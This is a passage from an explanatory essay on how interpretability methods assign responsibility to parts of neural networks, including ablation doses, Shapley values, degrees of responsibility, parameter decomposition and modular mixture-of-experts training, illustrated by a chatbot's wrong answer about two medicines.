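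Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair makes a component's "true effect" unclear. If a head has a large direct effect but the network fully compensates for its removal, the head could count as irrelevant, because removing it changes nothing, or as important but backed up by other components. They suspect that some self-repair occurs only because an experiment puts the network into a state that never occurred in training.

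Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the confusion comes from ablations that remove different amounts of signal. They asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a verdict on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the network's total effect on the verdict. They called these neurons the core and set them to chosen values instead of just switching them off.

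They measured each setting as a dose, $\lambda$. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and the model is reading the true one. A dose of +1 leaves the activity at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 1, as if the statement were false. Setting the neuron to zero, the usual way to switch it off, is a dose of −2. A researcher who does this to remove the signal for "true" therefore inserts an exaggerated signal for "false".

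Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later neurons, and similar directions in the weights, contributed to the verdict at each dose. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

If $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$, a neuron contributes −1.5 in the intact network, 0.5 when the core carries no signal, and 2.5 when the signal is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule throughout, although someone who compared only the first and last values would think it had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues call such a neuron a counterweight. Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

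On this account, the counterweights were already opposing the core before anyone intervened, so they affected the original answer. If a counterweight had been suppressing the word "safe" when the chatbot gave its bad medical answer, an ablation could make it look like a second source of the same error. The alignment between the core's weights and a later neuron's weights indicated fairly well how strongly the two were coupled, so researchers may be able to predict some compensation before they run an ablation.

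The evidence covers one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. The responses also stop following a straight line when the dose goes well beyond the normal range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but the two figures measure different things, and reversing a signal need not shrink the total as removing a head does. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. These results don't establish that the growth of a whole attention layer in Chinchilla has the same explanation.

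### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect measurements, an investigator would need a rule for dividing an effect between components that can compensate for each other. Suppose two layers, A and B, both push the chatbot towards telling the user that the medicines are safe to take together. The score for that answer is 10 with both layers, 10 with A alone, 9 with B alone and 0 with neither.

Removing one layer at a time gives A a credit of 1, because the score drops from 10 to 9 without it, and gives B a credit of 0. This leaves nine of the ten points unassigned, whereas the Shapley value divides all ten between the layers. One way to calculate it is to add the layers in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it is added.

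| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

For $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[V(S_R \cup \{i\}) - V(S_R)\bigr]$$

where $R$ runs over all the orders, $S_R$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the score with only those parts switched on. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. The credits add up to the whole score, parts that contribute equally get equal credit, a part that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two scores added together are the sums of the credits for each.

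These properties are attractive for dividing a profit, but they don't ensure that the result describes what happened. All of B's 4.5 points come from the order in which B joins before A, when the network doesn't yet have A. The chatbot that gave the bad answer had both layers, and with A present, B made no difference to the score.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used Shapley values to divide credit among all 256 of Mixtral's experts for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 of the possible orders of the experts, which took nearly nine days on one high-end processor.

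One expert in the first layer mattered far more than its neighbours on every task. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. Its contribution is unusually separable. But it was important for arithmetic, languages and capitals alike, so its importance doesn't reveal its function. Dixit and colleagues say that their method shows what a unit contributes, but not how.

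Elsewhere they found a lot of redundancy. The model scored about 65% on a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by about as much. When they removed the 40 that contributed most, accuracy fell to zero.

That last result points to a problem with Shapley values in large networks. When experts are added in random order, each is equally likely to join at any point, so about half the time more than half of the others are still missing. A model that fails completely without its 40 best experts probably works very badly with that many missing. Much of an expert's credit may therefore come from tests on networks that nobody would use.

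In a much smaller network that recognised handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found that redundancy also depends on training. Without a penalty on large weights, the network still reached 50% accuracy after losing the 40 most important of its 200 middle neurons. Networks trained with the penalty did no better than guessing. The penalty had made them rely on a few neurons, so removing neurons one at a time would give clearer results, but the network would also be more fragile.

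It may also be wrong to give separate credit to parts that work together. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to individual experts. The study used one set of facts to choose a layer and an expert in each of two models, then tested those choices on 128 new facts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of one expert in layer 44 recovered about half as much of the correct answer's lead over a false answer as restoring the output of all the layer's experts. Substituting the same expert's output from an unrelated fact did not help.

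In Mixtral, the chosen expert in layer 19 recovered less on average than the other active expert. Restoring the pair of experts that the router had picked worked better than restoring other pairs, so Lu and colleagues attribute the effect in Mixtral to the pair. Their method can support a claim about a single expert, as it did for Qwen3. Even there, however, the correct answer never became the model's top prediction, and the rest of the layer still contributed substantially.

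### Degrees of responsibility

McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation might answer their question about the responsible component. These theories ask what caused one particular event, and they do so by changing parts of a model of the situation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use such a theory to define a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

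Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the part in question. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so $k = 0$ and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so $k = 5$ and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

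Suppose the chatbot says "safe" whenever the score is 9 or more. With both layers on, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. If B were off, the answer would depend on A, because the score is 10 with A alone and 0 with neither layer. Turning B off is one change, so A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2, because B alone gives 9, so the answer would depend on B if A were off.

The degrees depend heavily on the cut-off. If the answer required a score of 10, B alone could never produce it. A's degree would be 1 and B's would be 0, although nothing inside the network had changed.

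B's degree also depends on how much detail the investigator includes in the causal model. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model includes only who threw, both throws count equally as causes. A better model also includes whose rock hit. Billy's didn't, so his throw is not a cause and his degree is 0. Suzy's is still 1/2, because the bottle's breaking depends on her throw only if Billy doesn't throw.

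Layer B might be in Billy's position. Suppose B pushes the answer towards "safe" only when A has not already done so, and that B was idle when the chatbot replied. The investigator can add B's activity to the causal model. In the simple model, B was a cause because the answer would have depended on it if A had been off. The full definition also requires the outcome to occur if the steps between B and the answer keep their actual values. With A off and B idle, the score is 0 and the chatbot doesn't say "safe". B therefore fails this requirement, and its degree of responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0.

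An investigator can in principle read B's output from a record of the original run, but it is harder to decide what counts as idle, since even a small update may matter to a later layer. If the score stays at 10 when B is removed, B may still be active, with something else cancelling out its effect. Another possibility is the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe, which are active in the intact network but work against the answer.

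The example now has four sets of results for the same two layers:

| Measure | What it asks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one layer | How far does the score fall without it? | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | What does it add on average, over all orders? | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Degree of responsibility, activity not recorded | How close was the answer to depending on it? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, B recorded as idle | The same | 1/2 | 0 |

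These measures answer different questions. The first shows what happens if a layer fails. The second suits someone who wants to divide up a total and is willing to count networks that never ran. The degree of responsibility is the most relevant to a particular incident, if the causal model is detailed enough. An engineer who wants to stop the bad answer needs something else, because the chatbot still says "safe" unless both layers are removed. Researchers who investigate teams of AI agents often look for the earliest decisive error instead.

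A degree of responsibility is still a statement about causes. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that it roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But people also consider what is normal when they name a cause, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) points out in its review of a refined version of the theory. For layer A, we can judge what is normal only from a record of what it usually does.

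Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they say a moral judgement would also need.

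A layer has no knowledge in this sense, so only people or organisations can have a degree of blame. Suppose a developer retrained layer A before release and believed there was a 20% chance that this would make the chatbot give the false reassurance. If the retraining would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in that case, the developer's degree of blame is $0.2 \times \tfrac12 = 0.1$. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. If proper testing would have revealed a 90% chance, the degree of blame rises to 0.45, even though both layers behaved exactly as before.

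## The search for modules in ordinarily trained networks

Designers set the boundaries of layers, attention heads and experts before training. Training might still produce modules, which are parts that each do a definite job and that an engineer can change or remove with little effect on other jobs. The boundaries of these modules could differ from the ones the designers set. For instance, the neurons that matter most for medicine are scattered across many experts. If the boundaries do differ, someone investigating the bad medical answer would need to find the modules before testing any of them.

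### Clusters of connected neurons

A module should have strong connections inside it and weak ones to the rest of the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, searched for groups of neurons with this property. They took the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a connection. A standard algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, aiming for a low value of

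$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W_i}{V_i}$$

where $V_i$ adds up the connection strengths of all the neurons in cluster $i$, and $W_i$ is the portion that leads to other clusters. If $V_i$ is 100 and 20 of that leads out, the cluster adds 0.2 to the score. Twelve equal clusters chosen at random would score about 11, because roughly eleven twelfths of each cluster's connections would lead out.

A network can also get a low score just because a few of its weights are very large. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled networks. Large image-recognition networks that other researchers had trained did better than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The results for smaller networks depended on the training method. One mid-sized image network usually did no better than its shuffled versions unless its training combined dropout with pruning,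 which deletes small weights.

Some evidence suggested that clusters follow the structure of the task. Some networks were trained to add two digits shown side by side, so it would help to process each digit separately. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained to identify a digit from two pictures of it. The raw clusterability scores did not show this difference.

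Clusterability depends only on the weights, so a well-separated cluster might still perform several functions, or none that anyone can describe. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the clusters do in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They reasoned that if one group of neurons alone performs a necessary sub-task, removing it should harm the network, and its neurons should respond to the same features of the input. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

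Clusters ranked as unusually important more often than chance would predict, but their average importance was not always higher than that of random groups. This can happen if a few clusters matter a great deal and most of the others matter slightly less than a random group. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same features, but not to the same class of object, so these results don't support calling one cluster the part that recognises dogs. The test of importance measured the network's overall performance, so it can show that a cluster matters but not which sub-task it performs.

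### Weight masks and the reuse test

The search can also start from a function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a task, froze the network's weights and gave every weight a switch. They trained the switches to keep the network good at the task with as few weights as possible. The weights left on are the module for that task. Each switch had to be fully on or fully off, because switches that could rescale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

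They checked whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights wherever it performs the same function (module reuse).

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The masks for adding and multiplying overlapped more near the input and output than in the middle, so the networks were partly specialised.

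Csordás and colleagues tested reuse with two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$. Each had separate inputs and outputs, but one adder could have computed both. For each sum, they found a mask, removed the weights it selected, and measured the accuracy of the remaining network. They tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and a recurrent network, which processes it over several steps.

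| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had scored 100% on both sums. Each had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. If either had used a single adder, removing that adder would have ruined both sums.

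Csordás and colleagues offer an explanation. To share an adder, a network would have to route the second pair of numbers to it and route the result back to a different output. The same weights have to learn both the routing and the addition, and nothing in ordinary training favours keeping the two separate. The two pairs also start out with separate connections, so training can more easily build an adder along each path. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operation was the same.

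If a network has two separate adders, an engineer could correct one without disturbing the other, but any error they shared would remain in the second. A manufacturer that discovers a badly designed brake valve can look up every car that contains one. A neural network has no such parts list, so the engineer would have to find each copy of the adder by experiment and could never be sure of having found them all.

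A transformer avoids one cause of duplication because it applies the same weights to every token, so it doesn't need a second adder for numbers later in a sentence. But Csordás and colleagues also trained transformers to follow short written commands, and found weights used only for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to all of them. If the chatbot had learned about drug interactions this way, an engineer might correct its answer to a direct question about two medicines, but the same error could still appear when a user asked for a weekly pill schedule.

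### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A mask keeps or removes each weight as a whole. Parameter decomposition allows several mechanisms to share one weight, so that 0.5 of a weight of 0.7 might belong to one mechanism and 0.2 to another. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the method. They treat all the network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and split it into lists of the same length:

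$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

There are infinitely many ways to write a list as a sum, so they set three requirements. The parts must be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. They must be minimal, meaning the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. And each part must be simple, meaning it uses as few directions and layers as possible.

Training for minimality takes three steps:

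1. Run the network on an input and estimate how much each part contributed to the output.
2. Add up only the parts that contributed most, and run the network again with those weights alone.
3. Adjust the parts so that the second output moves closer to the first.

Braun and colleagues tested this on small networks where they could say what the mechanisms should be. One was the toy model of superposition that represents five features with two numbers. Its weights form a grid with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Their method found five parts, each pointing in almost the same direction as one column (a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction), but the parts were about 11% too short. Standard ways of factorising such a grid give at most two parts. But training was fragile in this network, and they had to adjust the method to make it work.

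Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several. The method found a part for each function, although some parts also computed a little of a second function. When Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the parts they recovered used neurons in both layers, and more of them mixed two functions.

In that last network, each function's mechanism ran through both layers, so an investigator would have no good way to say which layer was responsible for an error in a function. A mechanism can also be spread across several attention heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to recent tokens.

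### How large a model can researchers split?

The original method required too much compute for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims in a different way. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method works with smaller pieces and learns to predict which ones matter for an input. Each piece reads the activity along one direction and writes along another.

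Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to their 67-million-parameter language model. They split its 24 weight matrices (the grids of numbers inside its layers) into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect. The model used an average of only 205 pieces per token. They also made the test of minimality much harder by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, including the most damaging combinations.

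The pieces only partly passed. When the model ran on just the pieces rated as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces found some that did moderate damage, but a search 16 times as long found some that wrecked the output. An investigator who ruled out each of those pieces separately could be wrong about them as a group.

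Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a repair by hand. They found a piece that was active when the model was about to complete a typed face such as ":)", and rewrote it to promote the letter "o", which makes a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional retraining on 947 examples had the same kind of effect and disturbed other text less. With only 10 examples, retraining still disturbed the surrounding words less than the edit did, but not text elsewhere. The edit's success is encouraging for the third condition, independent repair, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case in which a few pieces seemed to deal only with such faces.

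In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split only one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B, into 36,864 pieces. Qwen-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters and is the largest model in this line of work. The largest model they split throughout was GPT-2 small, where they divided 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. Each piece is tied to a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces were interpretable by showing a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece. The model identified the odd one out 57% of the time for pieces from Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing and 22% for pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, but in absolute terms the other features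 changed far more than the chosen one.

Cao and colleagues train their pieces to reproduce a matrix's output on real text. They no longer require the pieces to add up to the matrix's weights, or train them to withstand removal in arbitrary combinations. The pieces are easier to understand, but there is less reason to think that they are the network's own mechanisms.

Someone investigating the medical answer might not need to split the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which could be questions about medicines. The method needs much less computing power than splitting the whole model.

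### More than one set of parts

All these methods assume that there is something definite to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that each computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

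When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this type rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which learn many. Méloux and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

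Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a milder version in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one example, the model was asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. It has to identify Simba as the main character to reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only for the main character. The answer usually changed to Simba, which never happened when 12 random neurons were changed in the same way.

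Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on this question and others like it. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure and 4 of the 13 where it had been confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows that there are several ways to change an answer, but not that the original answer had several equally good explanations.

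Parameter decomposition has a partial defence, because its requirements exclude many explanations that a circuit test would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output for that text. Although this decomposition would match the model perfectly while explaining nothing, it fails their test because switching on the parts for other texts would spoil the output.

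They also checked whether the number of pieces depended on their settings, as it can with sparse autoencoders. When they allowed the method between half and four times the original number, it always used 6,500 to 7,000. But when they repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a piece and its closest match in another run had an average similarity of only 0.28. Identical pieces would score 1, and pieces before training scored 0.01. The method seems to determine the number of pieces much more reliably than the pieces themselves.

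Bushnaq and colleagues accept that many decompositions may be equally good, and are unsure how much agreement between runs should count. One method that splits up activity instead of weights reached an agreement of 0.81 between runs, yet it produced more parts whenever they allowed it more. Agreement can therefore come from a bias in the method that all the runs share.

Others think an explanation need not be unique. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues, who discuss this view, point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For those who do want a single explanation, they suggest stricter causal tests, including requiring a justification for whatever the explanation leaves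 out, or requiring the explanation to pass several kinds of test at once.

### If two witnesses disagree

Suppose the case of the two medicines goes to court, and each side calls a witness who has decomposed the chatbot into parts. One witness finds a part that recalls drug interactions and says it was too weak. The other finds no such part, but finds one that produces reassurance and says it was too strong. Both decompositions reproduce the chatbot's answers equally well.

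The court could first ask what each witness predicts. Suppose the first expects that strengthening the recall part will correct the answer without affecting advice about doses, and the second expects the dose advice to get worse. An engineer can make the change and see what happens. Accuracy on past answers is a weaker test, because very different mechanisms can produce identical behavior. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks all reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Parts found in a retrained version of the chatbot would therefore be poor evidence about the version that gave the bad answer.

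The court should also ask whether a part has anything to do with medicines. In another of Yavuz's experiments, switching off 12 chosen neurons cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the city was, rather than facts about particular capitals. Giving them the activity they had on questions about other cities therefore changed nothing.

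If the witnesses still agree on every prediction, an engineer can use either account to plan a repair. A finding that a particular part was at fault would be harder to defend, because it would depend on which method the witness had used. This problem doesn't arise with a brake valve, which is manufactured as a separate part. Each side could also run several decompositions and present the one that best supported its case. A court could limit this by requiring witnesses to choose their method in advance, repeat it from several random starting points and report only the parts that recur.

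If one company trained the whole chatbot, the disagreement does not change who has to answer for it. It might if one company trained the original model and another retrained it on medical text. Subtracting the original weights from the retrained ones gives exactly what the second company changed, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers could decompose that difference by itself. The second company's changes are a matter of record, unlike the boundaries between mechanisms. But those changes work only in combination with the original weights, so the court would still have to decide whether the error came from the changes, the original model or the combination of the two.

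## Networks trained to have separable parts

Two witnesses can disagree about a chatbot's parts because nobody fixed the boundaries before training. A developer could fix them by training each part on its own kind of text or by limiting which parts can learn from which text. An investigator would then start with a list of parts and each part's intended job.

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), Krishnamurthy and Watkins proposed judging such networks by whether an investigator can trace an error to either the gate (their word for the router) or one of the modules, called experts, that it chooses between. They tested small networks in which the gate and experts learned together. With six clusters of points and two experts, each expert handled its own clusters. With handwritten digits and five experts, the gate used only three experts and sent most digits to one of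 them. When they mixed digits with pictures of clothes, a single expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

They then trained five experts separately, each on two digits, and trained a gate to choose between them. This gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. New experts trained with it also made fewer errors than new experts trained with the gate from joint training. The digits could therefore be divided cleanly among the experts without losing accuracy, but joint training did not produce that division.

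### Sharing experts within a document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to divide a language model cleanly by subject without telling it which subjects exist. They relied on the fact that a document is usually about one subject. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token has to use experts from that pool. The router chooses the experts to which it assigns the highest average probability over the document's tokens.

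In this invented example, a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two.

| Token | A | B | C | D | Standard choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofen" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | A |
| "naproxen" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | A |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | D | B |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 | | Pool: A and B |

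In a standard model, expert D might receive the word "the" from every document, but under the new rule, "the" in a medical leaflet goes to one of the experts assigned to that leaflet.

EMO has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Wang and colleagues varied the pool size at random between documents so that users could later keep a subset of any size. They also computed the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once so that it did not conflict with the pools.

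They trained EMO and a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of the five comparisons, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the standard model. It was behind on the same four in a shorter training run, so the gap is probably real, though small.

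EMO still works with most of its experts deleted. For each exam subject, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how much weight the router gave them on a few examples and kept only the top ones. With 32 of the 128 experts left in each layer, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With 16 left, the scores fell by about 3 and 15 points.

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. In the standard model, the groups were things like prepositions and definite articles, while in EMO they were subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. This pattern was much weaker in the early layers.

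So EMO comes closer to meeting the first condition, a statable function, but for groups of experts rather than single ones. An investigator could rerun the question about the two medicines with only the health group switched on. If the false reassurance persisted, the other experts would not be needed to explain it, although the attention layers and the always-on expert still might be. The test is less informative about separability, because it shows that a group is enough for its subject but not how well the other 96 experts would answer medical questions without it.

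One early result on independent repair comes from Wang and colleagues, who retrained a group of 32 experts by itself and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the retrained group alone, perhaps because the router could again choose from the other 96 experts.

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to make experts narrow enough that each had a single function. Monet has 262,144 experts in every layer, built by pairing 512 first halves with 512 second halves to save memory. At 4.1 billion parameters, the better of its two designs averaged 51.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a conventional model of similar size. The researchers report that they could remove the model's knowledge of a subject or a language by switching off experts, without harming general performance.

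Labels can still be inaccurate at this size. One expert, labelled "chemical compounds", responds to the O in HClO and the SO in SO2, but also to the F in "Formula F2", the name of a recipe containing red algae. Repairing an expert is also awkward, because rewriting one of its halves changes the 511 other experts that share that half.

### Experts with separate owners

A single research team trained all of EMO's experts together, so finding the faulty group would not change who has to answer for it. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is different. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations such as hospitals and banks that have useful text but cannot share it. It works as follows:

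1. The institute trains a public model and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one, and trains it on its own data. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen, including the attention layers.
3. The owner also trains one row of the router, which scores tokens for its expert.
4. Someone collects the experts, stacks the rows into a single router and runs the result as an MoE model.

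The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 when the experts trained with that model and 38.8 when they trained without it.

The full version of FlexOlmo combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with equal computing power and 51.5 with about twice as much.

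Unlike jointly trained experts, this arrangement meets the fourth condition, an answerable party. If the hospital's expert contains a false statement about two medicines, the hospital is answerable because it chose the text, trained the expert and can retrain or withdraw it. Nobody else's data changed those weights. This does not settle whether the hospital would also be liable. The experiments used simulated owners, and the institute's team trained every expert, so nobody has yet tested how real owners would handle a complaint.

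Withdrawing an expert seems to work. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. They say that removing an expert is guaranteed to remove its data's influence. This is clearly true of the basic version, but an optional last step tunes the whole router on public text with every expert present, so the router's remaining rows may keep a slight trace of an expert that is later removed.

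Ownership becomes less clear once developers turn such a model into an assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to that stage and found that they could no longer keep the shared layers frozen. An expert trained to use software tools scored 20.3 on its own task with the shared word representations frozen and 46.4 when they could change. For mathematics and code, the attention layers had to change as well. The method then averages the resulting versions of each shared layer. Suppose a shared weight starts at 0.50, the mathematics team moves it to 0.58, the code team moves it to 0.54, and the tool and safety teams leave it alone. The merged model uses 0.53, a value that none of the four teams trained or tested.

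Even so, this model provides the best evidence so far for independent repair. Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, kept the other experts fixed and retrained the router. The code score rose by 16.5 points, and no other category changed by more than 1.9. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and changed the others by at most 1.1. These are averages over many questions, so individual answers may have changed more.

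### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

A developer with all the data in one place can also decide where a network stores what it learns about a subject. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked parts of the gradient depending on the text, so that text about a chosen subject mostly changed a chosen region of the network. The researchers could then delete that region.

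In the largest test of their first version, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they steered 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error more on ordinary educational text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). A little retraining repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

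Cloud and colleagues also noticed an effect they call absorption. Once labelled examples have taught a subject to one region of the network, the network tends to learn unlabelled text on that subject there too. This matters because nobody can label every relevant sentence in a training set.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured how much escapes. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and treated text in three ways:

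- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but changed only the removable weights.
- Some of the other articles passed through with the removable weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles passed through normally and could change any weight.

After deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology than one that had never seen the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology. Retraining took 350 steps to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 50 for a model whose biology had been suppressed after training. Training the model to have separable parts reduced its performance as much as using 5 or 6% less computing power would have.

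Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the removable subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. Spanish is an easy case, however, because it shares few words with English, whereas medicine shares most of its vocabulary and much of its reasoning with other subjects.

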